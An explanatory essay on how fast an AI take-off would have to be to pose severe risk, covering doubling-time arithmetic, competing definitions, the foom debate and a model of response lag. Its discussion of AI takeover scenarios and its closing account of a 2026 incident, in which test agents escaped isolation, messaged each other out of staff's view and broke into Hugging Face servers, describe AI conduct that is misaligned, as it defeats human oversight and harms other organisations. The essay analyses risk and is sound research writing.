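# How fast and how discontinuous an AI take-off must be for the risk to be severe

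## How is the speed of a take-off measured?

An AI take-off is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or from modest effects on the world to transformative ones. Some researchers expect it to last decades, and many expect years. Others have long argued that it could be over in hours or days, because AI systems would improve themselves faster than anyone could follow.

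Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe have often assumed this last version, an overnight take-off. In the most extreme case, economic output rises a thousandfold within a day. People who find this absurd sometimes dismiss the danger as well. Whether that follows depends on how fast a take-off must be to cause a catastrophe, and whether it must break suddenly from earlier progress. Answering these questions requires putting a number on "fast", and writers on the subject have used several.

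### Doubling times

The usual measure for the whole economy is gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. It has recently grown by about 3% a year. A growth rate can be converted into a doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double at that rate. If g is the yearly growth rate written as a fraction, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g). This gives 23.4 years at 3% growth and 2.6 years at 30%, about ten times the recent rate. Growth above 30% a year is called explosive growth.

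A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, since ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. For output to rise a thousandfold in one day, it would have to double about every 2.4 hours.

| Pace of growth | Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 23.4 years | about 234 years |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | about 26 years |
| Doubling every year | 1 year | about 10 years |
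| Doubling every month | 1 month | about 10 months |
| Overnight take-off, extreme case | 2.4 hours | 1 day |

An economy that doubled every month would grow about 280 times as fast as today's, measured by doubling time, and would multiply its output 4,096-fold in a year. That is still about 300 times slower than the extreme overnight case in the bottom row, a thousandfold increase in a day. So someone can dismiss the overnight case and still expect faster growth than any in history.

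### Three definitions

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the speed of a take-off by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. He called a take-off fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if months to years, and slow if decades to centuries. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, notes that the speed of a take-off affects which kinds of response would be feasible.

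The classes are rough (a take-off of several weeks falls between two of them), but the bigger problem is knowing when to start timing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI ability may stay "jagged", exceptional in some domains and weak in others. Such a system has no single moment at which it reaches human level.

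In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow take-off that avoids the problem by using only world output. Take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

Even a "slow" take-off would be fast by recent standards, since doubling output in four years takes average growth of 19% a year, six times the recent rate. Suppose annual growth rose from 3% to 6, 12, 25, 50 and then 100% in successive years. Output would have multiplied by 2.2 in the four years before the last one, so this would pass the main test for a slow take-off, even though growth took only five years to climb from 3% to 100%. It would fail the companion test, because output would have grown by less than half in the eight years before its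 first two-year doubling. Whether a take-off counts as slow can therefore depend on the timescale used to test it.

World output has rarely failed this test. Daniel Kokotajlo, working for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of gross world product for periods in which output doubled without having already doubled in at most four times as many years. He found one from 4,000 to 3,000 BC and probably another from 10,000 to 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The figures for such early dates are sparse, so the search gives only weak evidence about those two cases. It gives better evidence that the industrial revolution, despite its upheaval, was a slow take-off in Christiano's sense.

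The third definition comes from Tom Davidson, who published a model of take-off speeds in 2023 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson starts the clock once AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and stops it once the share reaches 100%. Several words in that sentence carry a technical meaning:

- A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does. Much of a plumber's work qualifies, such as diagnosing the fault and choosing a plan.
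- The percentages weight each task by what people earned doing it in 2020.
- "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.
- "Automate" requires enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone now doing the task.

Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. A 5% threshold might reflect one isolated success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. World output is around $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for human labour, so 20% corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year of extra output.

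Davidson's simulations took a median of 2.9 years to go from 20% to 100%, with a 10% chance each of taking less than 0.8 years or more than 12.5. Davidson then used his own judgment to adjust for things the model leaves out, including sudden jumps and delays in deployment. This gave a median of 3 years and a wider range of 0.3 to 20 years.

The period Davidson measures ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins. Davidson chose the earlier period, from AI that is below human level but hugely useful to AI that matches people at everything, because the larger disagreement seemed to be there. For the later period, from human level to superintelligence, Davidson's best guess was less than a year. By Bostrom's definition, that would be a moderate take-off unless it took only days or weeks.

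Two people can thus agree about everything that will happen and still disagree about whether take-off will be fast. Imagine that AI goes from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in three years and reaches superintelligence nine months later, while regulation and a shortage of robots hold world economic growth at 5%. Davidson's measure gives three years and Bostrom's gives "moderate". Christiano's gives no result yet, but it will classify the take-off as "fast" if the robots then arrive all at once and output doubles within a year.

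### Capabilities and impact

The example depends on a distinction that Davidson draws in the longer *Takeoff speeds report*. Capabilities take-off is the speed at which AI systems' abilities improve, and impact take-off is the speed at which their effects on output, weapons or society grow. Bostrom's and Davidson's main measures are of capabilities take-off, while Christiano's is of impact take-off. For economic impact, Davidson would measure the time from when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world output until a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, such as a tenfold rise in the growth rate. A simpler version is the time it takes for growth to rise from 5% a year to 20%, when Davidson expects people to be struggling to keep up.

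Fast growth in AI capabilities makes fast impact more likely, but one can be fast while the other is slow. If rules and safety concerns keep advanced AI out of most workplaces, and those barriers come down over several decades, a sudden leap in capabilities changes the world gradually. Impact can also be sudden when capabilities grow gradually. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation blocks nearly all economic effects until a system with goals its makers did not intend takes control by force, and impact jumps from almost nothing to total.

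Sarma and colleagues split the path further into three stages, which are when a capability first exists, when widely used products include it, and when society measurably changes. The gaps between these stages have varied enormously. In American manufacturing, productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after firms first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A computer scientist who forecasts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct, since they are forecasting different stages.

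Limited physical inputs can make economic output take off later or more slowly than AI capability, even where nobody objects to AI. In the growth model behind the *Takeoff speeds report*, an unlimited supply of cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if machines, buildings and technology stay fixed. That is two of the roughly ten doublings needed for a thousandfold rise. The other eight would have to come from new technology and capital, which take time to develop and build.

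Total output can also make steady growth in AI look sudden, as *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total output then rises by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second, 80% in the third and more than 400% in the fourth. The world economy fails Christiano's test badly, even though AI grew at the same rate throughout. Someone tracking AI itself would have had years of notice, while someone tracking only gross world product would have had perhaps one year. This is one reason some critics reject output as a measure of danger.

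### High growth, rising growth and jumps

People use "fast" for three properties of a growth curve. The simplest is a high growth rate. An economy that grows by 30% every year is about a thousand times its original size after 26 years, even though its growth rate never rises.

When the growth rate rises, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose each takes half as long, starting with 24 years, then 12, then 6. The first ten doublings take just under 48 years in all, and the tenth takes 17 days. If the pattern continued, the eighteenth would take less than two hours. Real economies would meet physical limits long before then, but the example shows that a take-off can have no jumps and count as slow by Christiano's test at every scale, yet still end overnight.

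World output followed roughly this pattern for a few centuries. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists doublings that took 539 years up to 1500, 223 up to 1820, 83 up to 1870 and 33 up to 1913, so the ratio of each doubling time to the next was between 2 and 3. Then the acceleration faded. The doubling that ended in 1977 took 15 years, and the most recent, which ended in 2019, took 19. Davidson guesses that AI would bring a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 before the ratio settled slightly below 2, with a better than one-in-five chance of a ratio above 8.

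A discontinuity is a sudden departure from the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures its size by how many years of progress at the old pace happen at once. In its invented example, a quantity stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new invention raises it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything bigger large.

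The quantity in that example jumped, but it rose by only a third in five years, an average of less than 6% a year, which isn't fast in any ordinary sense. After the jump, it may well go back to gaining 2 units a year. By contrast, a quantity that has doubled every month for years and continues to do so rises a thousandfold in ten months with a discontinuity of zero. A take-off of that sort, with no sudden jump, is called continuous, but it is not necessarily gentle.

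When a jump is measured in years of progress at the old rate, the same gain counts as a larger jump if the old trend was slower. If world output had been growing steadily at 3% a year, a single year in which it doubled would be a jump of about 22 years, and a thousandfold increase in a single day would be a jump of about 234 years. But a quantity that was already doubling every month would have to double 120 times at once to make a jump of just ten years.

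The old trend is also partly a matter of opinion. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says that its researchers use judgement in deciding how to extend past progress. This choice can greatly change the measured size of a jump. Compared with Royal Navy ships of the line, the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time in size if one assumes that ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if one assumes that their growth had itself been accelerating. People may therefore disagree about whether AI progress has jumped because they fit different curves to the earlier data.

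A trend can also steepen sharply without jumping. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, growth in the land speed record went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year. Yet AI Impacts found no record more than ten years ahead of a single linear trend, though splitting the history into several trends produces four small discontinuities. For anyone trying to keep up, the faster growth surely mattered more than whether any one car beat the trend by a decade.

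### What counts as severe

Severe risk means a substantial chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. There is no agreed threshold for "substantial", but by any ordinary standard one chance in twenty would qualify and one in a billion would not. Mass unemployment, or a cyberattack that shut down a country's power grid for a month, would be a disaster but would not count as severe in this sense, because people could still recover.

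Davidson's definition of take-off comes close to this threshold in terms of capability. Davidson thinks that by the time AI could replace all human cognitive work, it very likely could permanently disempower all of humanity "if it wanted to". Measures of take-off speed concern when AI systems become able to do this. Whether any of them would do it, or whether some group of people would use them to do it, is a separate question.

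The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer prevent a catastrophe, even if it has not yet happened. This moment can come before the take-off ends. A take-off could last ten years by any of the three definitions and leave people only the first two years to act.

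## What does the argument for an overnight take-off assume?

If a take-off lasts a day, the point of no return comes within that day or before it, so people must finish preparing before the take-off starts. That was a conclusion of the classic argument for AI catastrophe, which developed over about fifty years. The oldest part of the argument contains no estimate of speed.

### From Good to Bostrom

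Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that a machine could observe the results of its own behaviour and modify its programs to do better. In the mid-1960s the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes both passages, neither of which gives a timescale for the process.

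The argument's claim about speed comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In late 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky predicted that at some point an AI system would pull far ahead of everything else in the world over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Both men called this "foom".

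Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting an overnight take-off was that an AI system that rewrote itself would be improving its own ability to make improvements. Earlier kinds of progress lacked this feedback. Evolution improved brains, but better brains did not make evolution work faster. People improve technology, but their brains stay much the same. Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement should either die out quickly, because each improvement fails to yield the next, or accelerate explosively. It would proceed at a pace people could follow only if diminishing returns had exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

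Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the fullest version of the argument. It added a long account of what such a system might want and why people might be unable to stop it. It also argued that AI would probably not move slowly from human level to superintelligence, because the system would contribute to the research just when further improvements might be easy to find. In a fast take-off, people might notice nothing unusual until it was too late to stop the system.

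### Five premises

Hanson, the best-known critic of the overnight take-off story, gave its most concrete version in a 2017 post on Overcoming Bias. He described an AI system and a small supporting team, both insignificant on a global scale. The team finds a big innovation in the system's design. The improved system helps the team find several more, while every other AI project improves much less. Soon the system is better than the rest of the world put together at some key task, such as stealing resources or making further innovations, and it uses this advantage to take over. This all takes "hours to months", so an overnight take-off is at the short end even in this scenario.

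Hanson argued that foom depends on more assumptions than its believers tend to notice. Someone can think that machines will soon become far smarter than people, and that a world full of them will innovate much faster than ours, and still reject foom. To believe in foom, they must also accept that one small project could outpace everyone else.

The argument has five premises, and they differ in how much speed they need.

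| Premise | Does it need extreme speed? |
|---|---|
| Little warning: AI looks unremarkable until shortly before the take-off | No. It needs progress to come in a lump, however fast growth is afterwards |
| One system: a single project reaches human level well ahead of the rest | Only relative speed. The leader must improve faster than rivals can copy or catch up |
| Rapid self-improvement: the system goes from human level to far beyond it | Yes. The hours or days enter the argument here |
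| Harmful goals: the system pursues something that people would want to prevent | No, although speed leaves fewer chances to notice and correct the goals |
| No one can stop it | Not always. Speed is one way to defeat resistance, and deception or a large lead are others |

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) explains the premise that human-level AI could arrive with little warning. Suppose human-level AI depends on a single discovery that will take 200 years on average to make. Each year, including the next, then has about a half-percent chance of producing it, and nobody can tell from earlier progress that it is close. If human-level AI depends on thousands of small discoveries instead, people who have made half of them can be fairly sure that the rest will not arrive next year.

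The argument that an AI would have harmful goals does not assume a fast take-off. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, and that most goals give a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Both claims could be true of a system that took thirty years to develop. But a fast take-off indirectly makes harmful goals more likely, because developers have less chance to see weaker systems misbehave first.

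In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah guessed that the chance of doom would be about 70%, perhaps more, if AI went from below human level to 10,000 times human level within a week. Overall, Shah put the chance that AI would cause extinction by working against people at only about 10%, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. The largest single reason for this lower estimate was that he expected AI to develop gradually. Shah stressed that he had little confidence in these guesses. Even so, a 10% chance of extinction is a severe risk, and Shah gave that estimate while thinking a sudden take-off unlikely.

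Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student working on AI safety, pointed out in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019) that a system would need to be more than smarter than one person to avoid being stopped. It would have to outwit all of humanity, including people with inside knowledge of how it worked, and it would start without property or legal protection. Proponents of an overnight take-off can reply that humanity would have no time to organise.

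None of the five premises is about economic output. The thousandfold rise in a day is an illustration that marks the extreme end of the scale, and someone can accept the whole classic argument without expecting such a rise. Yudkowsky said in a later discussion that he expected world growth to stay around 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. Even Shah's bad case would be about five times slower than a thousandfold rise in a day, if ability could be measured in such units.

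### Brain in a box

In a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used the phrase "brain in a box" for the scenario behind the classic argument. In this scenario, AI systems do narrow jobs for years without changing the world much. Then one project builds a system with roughly the general abilities of a human mind, and there are no other AI systems of similar ability that could help to check it.

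Garfinkel noticed that this story contains two jumps, which people often treat as one and call "fast take-off". The first is the sudden arrival of human-level AI in a world of much weaker systems, and the second is the explosive growth that follows. Bostrom, Good and Yudkowsky had all written about the explosive growth, but Garfinkel found surprisingly little argument for the sudden arrival. Bostrom's chapter on the speed of take-off measures from the point when AI reaches human level. Self-improvement cannot easily explain the sudden arrival, because no system can do a researcher's job before then.

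The explosion also looks different if AI systems approach human level gradually, because they start to speed up AI research before any of them can match a person at everything. Suppose AI does part of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Most of the acceleration comes with the last few tasks, which gives some support to the expectation of an explosion. But the acceleration begins early enough for people to notice, and rival firms would probably be going through it at the same time.

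In a 2020 discussion on the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, Shah and another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, considered what someone would have to show to defend the sudden arrival. Shlegeris observed that AI was improving steadily as researchers applied fairly ordinary ideas to more data and computing power. A defender must therefore argue that some other approach will avoid this slow path and reach human level first. Shah added that the new approach would have to reach that level very quickly, and that researchers must have missed it for 60 years.

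Shlegeris suggested this might happen because the number of very talented young people who had wanted to be AI researchers since they were teenagers had possibly risen tenfold in a decade, and some problems may be solvable only by such people. He granted that a new idea taking AI rapidly to human level was "an insane sounding claim", but still found it plausible. I think "possible" is a better word, since most of those young people went to work on the approach that already existed, as Shah pointed out.

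Someone can doubt that advanced AI will arrive suddenly and still think the take-off could be fast. Gleave thought a discontinuity extremely unlikely, but found it plausible that world output would double in six months before it had ever doubled in 24 months. He doubted a discontinuity because AI had advanced through an accumulation of tricks and computing power, and because developers would train systems almost as capable beforehand. He thought a jump would most likely come from a set of narrow systems that became far more useful once the set was complete, though people could fill in for the missing pieces and make the jump smaller.

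In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* (2020), Garfinkel wrote that many people who worked on AI risk, himself included, had grown more sceptical of the classic arguments over the previous two or three years. He partly credited Christiano's 2018 post on slow take-off, and noted that Hanson and Katja Grace of AI Impacts had written good critiques more than a decade earlier.

### Small pieces, many firms

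Hanson has objected since 2008 that innovation comes in many small pieces, found by many different firms. He told AI Impacts that the best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, with the biggest jumps making up a small part of the total improvement. Citations follow a similar pattern in every academic field, including mathematics, with the most-cited papers receiving a relatively small share of the total. Big ideas also tend to need many small ones before they are useful. If intelligence is a large collection of specialised tools, a team that finds one more tool gains only a small lead over rivals who have most of the others.

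Citations measure credit, which may have little to do with how much a discovery improves a working system. Locomotives are a better comparison, but they never helped design their successors, as AI systems might. Hanson described a more direct test, which is to vary the architecture of AI systems and measure the difference in performance. If a better architecture adds 10%, it is useful but will not let anyone take over the world. If it multiplies performance by 10 or 100, one team could suddenly get far ahead of the others.

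Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was the human brain. It is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet humans dominate the planet. A modest change to a mind may therefore make it far more capable. Hanson replies that the crucial change let people copy one another, so that knowledge could build up over generations. A person who grew up without that knowledge would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. AI systems already learn from what people have written, so they cannot gain that advantage a second time. They might gain a similar one, though, if every copy of a system could share what any copy had learned.

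A stronger reply is that even small discoveries can add up to fast progress if they come quickly enough. If each discovery improves a system by 1%, a thousandfold improvement takes about 694 discoveries. Researchers who make two a week would need almost seven years, while AI systems that make a hundred a day would need one week. The size of each discovery therefore matters much less for the pace of progress than for whether a single project can get far ahead, since rivals will be making discoveries too.

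Hanson, the leading critic of foom, also expects rapid change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from someone in Yudkowsky's camp, quotes him as writing that the world economy is likely to go through a transition of roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months or faster. That growth would be explosive, since an economy that doubled every three months would grow a thousandfold in two and a half years.

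### The speed of a feedback loop

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace questioned the inference that Good left open, pointing out that feedback loops can run at very different rates. Technology already helps people to improve technology, and no explosion has followed on the scale that Yudkowsky describes. Someone who predicts a rapid catastrophe needs evidence that the feedback loop in AI development is fast.

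In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to show how abruptly a process can cross the threshold into self-sustaining growth. Physicists in Chicago built the reactor in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. For weeks the pile could not sustain a chain reaction. Then the last layers raised the number of neutrons that each neutron produced above one, to 1.0006, and the reaction began to grow by itself.

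After the threshold, the reaction's speed depended on how much the number of neutrons grew each generation and how long a generation lasted. Each generation had 1.0006 times as many neutrons as the last, so the number doubled in about 1,155 generations. A generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average, so the reaction doubled roughly every two minutes. The world economy is also a feedback loop, because people invest part of its output in machines and research that raise later output. It doubles about every 23 years, which is some six million times slower than the reaction.

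For AI, one turn of the loop includes thinking of an improvement, testing it and often training a new model. If each turn doubled the system's ability, a thousandfold gain in a day would take about ten turns, leaving 2.4 hours for each. 80,000 Hours argues that an overnight explosion is implausible because experiments and training runs take time.

Yudkowsky's side can answer that the turns would get shorter, because AI systems may think much faster than people, learn more from small experiments, and find changes to a running program that need no new training run. This is a good reason to doubt that today's delays are permanent, but it gives less support to the keyhole argument, since many different strengths of return would produce a take-off slow enough for people to observe. If returns are a little too weak to sustain an explosion, progress may continue for a long time at a falling percentage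 rate, and if they are a little stronger than necessary, the acceleration may still take years to become dramatic.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the growth assumptions themselves in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The hypothesis requires self-improvement to produce accelerating growth in intelligence, and requires that growth to continue until AI is far beyond human level. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and gives several reasons to expect growth to slow:

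- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
- A process with many steps can go no faster than its slowest essential step allows.
- Computer chips run into physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the supply of energy.
- Huge increases in computing power have often bought modest gains in performance. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing to gain rating points at a steady rate.

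Much of the evidence about returns to research comes from the history of computer chips, and the two sides interpret it in opposite ways. Research effort on chips has risen about 18-fold since 1971 just to keep progress at a steady rate, which Thorstad takes as a sign of steeply diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours points instead to the resulting gains. The computing power of a chip rose a millionfold between 1971 and 2011, and by one estimate each doubling of investment raised computing power about fivefold.

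Both readings can be correct. With a fixed number of researchers, progress would have slowed, as Thorstad's argument implies. But in an intelligence explosion the number of researchers is not fixed, because better AI systems amount to more and better researchers. Ideas becoming harder to find stops the loop only if the difficulty grows faster than research effort. For chips, the difficulty grew more slowly by a comfortable margin, and whether the same is true of AI software is a separate empirical question.

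The chess example is weaker than it looks because ratings are a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Nobody has a unit for general intelligence that would show whether it is more like rating or more like odds. Physical limits certainly exist, but they would block a dangerous take-off only if they were close to human ability, and there is no obvious reason why they should be.

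Thorstad's point about slow steps is harder to answer, and it counts most against the shortest take-offs. If an essential training run takes a month, the whole process can't finish in a day, however much the other steps improve. A month-long run would be only a small obstacle to a take-off that lasts a year.

### Who still expects days?

Hanson remarked in 2019 that people seemed to be distancing themselves from foom without offering as many new reasons to work on AI risk early. This distancing has continued. 80,000 Hours says that early discussions were about whether an intelligence explosion could happen literally overnight, which few people now find plausible. That is the organisation's impression of the field, but it also cites a survey published in 2024, in which AI researchers put the chance that AI would become vastly more capable than humans within two years of matching them at about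 10%. 80,000 Hours considers that estimate too low.

The organisation sorts current views into two camps. The faster camp expects steady progress followed by an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, driven mainly by AI systems that improve AI software. The slower camp doubts that software alone can sustain one, and expects growth in chips and robots to produce an explosion over 5 to 20 years.

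Even enthusiastic proponents of a faster take-off tend to expect it to take months. In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into less than a year. That would multiply effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by 100,000 or more. At 100,000-fold a year, effective compute would double about every 22 days and take about seven months to grow a thousandfold. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gave about a 10% chance that take-off by his own measure would last under three months, and called that figure especially shaky.

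Yudkowsky stayed closest to the old view. In the discussion where he predicted 5% growth until everyone died, he said he would happily argue that world output would not double over any four-year period before AI consumed and transformed the solar system in a few days. An explosion that took longer could still catch people unprepared. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who has since joined the evaluation group METR, told Robert Wiblin in October 2025 that an explosion may be approaching and that society needs better early warning systems.

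## How fast is too fast for people to correct mistakes?

An early warning is useful only if people have time to act on it. *Argument for AI x-risk [existential risk] from loss of control through speed* (AI Impacts, 2024), by Katja Grace and two colleagues, argues that advances in AI may bring very rapid changes in AI itself, other technologies and society. To choose well, people need time to notice a problem, understand it and decide what to do. If change is fast enough, the paper argues, people will have almost no part in what happens, and a future that they do not keep choosing will probably be bad for them.

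Correcting mistakes during a fast take-off is like braking a car. The car travels some distance before the driver reacts and more while it brakes, so even perfect brakes can't prevent a crash if the driver has no time to press them. AI Impacts, in its overview of arguments for AI risk, uses the game Tetris, which speeds up until the player's moves become so bad that the player loses. Institutions are probably more like the Tetris player than the driver. A government that has a week to make a decision that needs a year will still decide something, but with less evidence and consultation.

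### Four kinds of speed

Grace and colleagues distinguish four ways in which AI might make things faster:

- AI systems may act much faster than the people they replace.
- Developers may produce new AI systems much faster than people produced earlier technologies of similar importance.
- AI may produce other new technologies, such as weapons, much faster than people did.
- Technological change may alter society much faster than before.

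AI systems already act too fast for people to follow. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped an isolated environment during tests of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over one weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Even 20,000 actions in 48 hours would be about seven a minute. Nobody could have approved them one by one, even though the world economy was growing at an ordinary rate at the time.

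Fast action is easier to prepare for than fast development. A bank can program transfer limits in advance to defend against software that attempts a thousand fraudulent transfers a second, and those limits keep working as long as the fraud stays the same. If the fraudsters get much better software every month, the bank has to keep inventing new defences. New weapons are harder still to defend against, because defenders must first learn what the weapons can do. Social change may be the hardest to keep up with, because voters, courts and schools have to change their minds, which machines can't do for them.

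### Five counterarguments

The same page lists five counterarguments. Two of them are that AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies have, and that the argument seems to apply to many technologies that never threatened humanity. Both are good reasons to look at actual rates of change, because the argument could be wrong about railways but right about a technology that changes a hundred times as fast.

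Another counterargument is that human extinction would be so unusual that anyone who predicts it carries a heavy burden of proof. That is fair, and speed alone does not meet the burden. A fast take-off takes away people's chance to correct mistakes, but there must also be a reason to expect mistakes that could cause extinction.

It is also unclear how much civilisation's survival has depended on deliberate steering. Nobody was in charge of the Industrial Revolution, but millions of people made small corrections to it. Engineers redesigned boilers that exploded, and cities built sewers after outbreaks of cholera. Such corrections also take time, so even if nobody ever steers the overall change, it could happen too fast for people to make them.

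The most important counterargument is that AI will speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them, as well as the dangers themselves. The strength of this argument depends on how the speed of detection and response compares with the speed of the dangers.

### A threshold for the doubling time

The following model is only an illustration. Let L be the response lag, the time people and institutions need to notice a problem, decide what to do and do it. Let D be the doubling time of some dangerous quantity. During the lag, the quantity doubles L/D times, so it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D).

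Now let k be the safety margin, which is how many times larger the quantity can become between the moment when people could first notice the problem and the point of no return. The response comes in time only if 2^(L/D) is no more than k. Taking logarithms gives the condition

D ≥ L / log₂(k).

If the lag is two years and the margin is a factor of two, the doubling time must be at least two years, which means growth of at most about 41% a year. If the lag is one year and the margin is a factor of ten, the quantity can double as often as every 3.6 months and the response will still come in time.

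| Response lag | Shortest safe doubling time, twofold margin | Tenfold margin | Hundredfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 7.2 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 1 month | 1 month | 9 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 year | 1 year | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
| 2 years | 2 years | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 10 years | 10 years | 3 years | 1.5 years |

The extreme overnight case has a doubling time of 2.4 hours. Doubling times of 3.6 months and two years are about 1,100 and 7,300 times as long, so if people take a year or two to respond, they lose the ability to correct mistakes at speeds far below that of an overnight take-off. In the overnight case, they would have to finish responding within eight hours to stay inside a tenfold margin.

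The model assumes a constant growth rate, so it is too optimistic about a take-off that accelerates. Suppose a quantity doubles in 12 months, then in another 6, then in 3 and then in 1.5. After 22.5 months it has grown 16-fold, whereas a quantity that doubled every year would have grown less than fourfold. People who judged the time available from the first doubling would greatly overestimate it. The lag must also include the time a response takes to work, because a law that passes today may not change what companies do until next year.

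In comments on Asya Bergal's summary of his AI Impacts interview, Rohin Shah considered whether AI might accelerate progress so much that people could not adapt. He found this more plausible than the other indirect dangers he had considered, but pointed out that the Industrial Revolution had not had this effect. Yet even during the 33-year doubling that ended in 1913, world output grew by less than a quarter in ten years. Institutions that needed a decade to respond faced a world economy only modestly larger than when they started. The precedent is reassuring about growth at that pace, but it is little evidence about growth ten or a hundred times as fast.

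### Which quantity is dangerous?

With a ten-year lag, anything that grows by more than about 7% a year will double before people respond. Many things grow that fast without hurting anyone, so the formula is useful only when the quantity is dangerous and someone can estimate the margin.

Growth in world output is a poor measure of whether a take-off is too fast. Doubling output in two years would be extraordinary, but twice as many houses and twice as much bread would not threaten human survival. Output matters mainly as a sign of other changes, such as growth in the number of automated factories that could make weapons.

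Computing power is a more direct measure of the danger. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, effective compute doubles about every 22 days, but the time people would have to respond depends as much on how large a rise would be dangerous, which nobody knows. They would have about 22 days if a system needed twice as much effective compute to evade its monitors, and about seven months if it needed a thousand times as much.

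Some harms can grow quickly while little else changes. A computer worm that doubled the number of infected machines every ten minutes would multiply that number by about a thousand in 100 minutes, yet it might barely affect that year's economic statistics. Stopping such an attack in time depends on how quickly engineers can disconnect machines, not on how quickly a legislature can pass a law.

### How long responses have taken

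The Hugging Face incident shows how long some recent responses to AI took. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's internal timeline. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in a shared service. Security staff repaired it, but the people leading the repair did not know about the agents' message board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents were online again, and on 11 July they gained control of Hugging Face servers. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, staff began to stop the tests that day, and the company disclosed its role on 21 July.

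OpenAI acted within hours of the alert. But by then the agents had been inside another company's systems for eight days, and more than seven weeks had passed since someone at OpenAI first saw the warning signs. The delay arose mainly because what one group knew hadn't reached another group that needed it, not because people react slowly. This is a common reason for slow responses in large organisations.

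Public institutions took longer to respond. On 9 September, two months after the breach, Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee was investigating, and called the company's decision to keep testing "reckless", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies then agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, which is 204 days after the breach.

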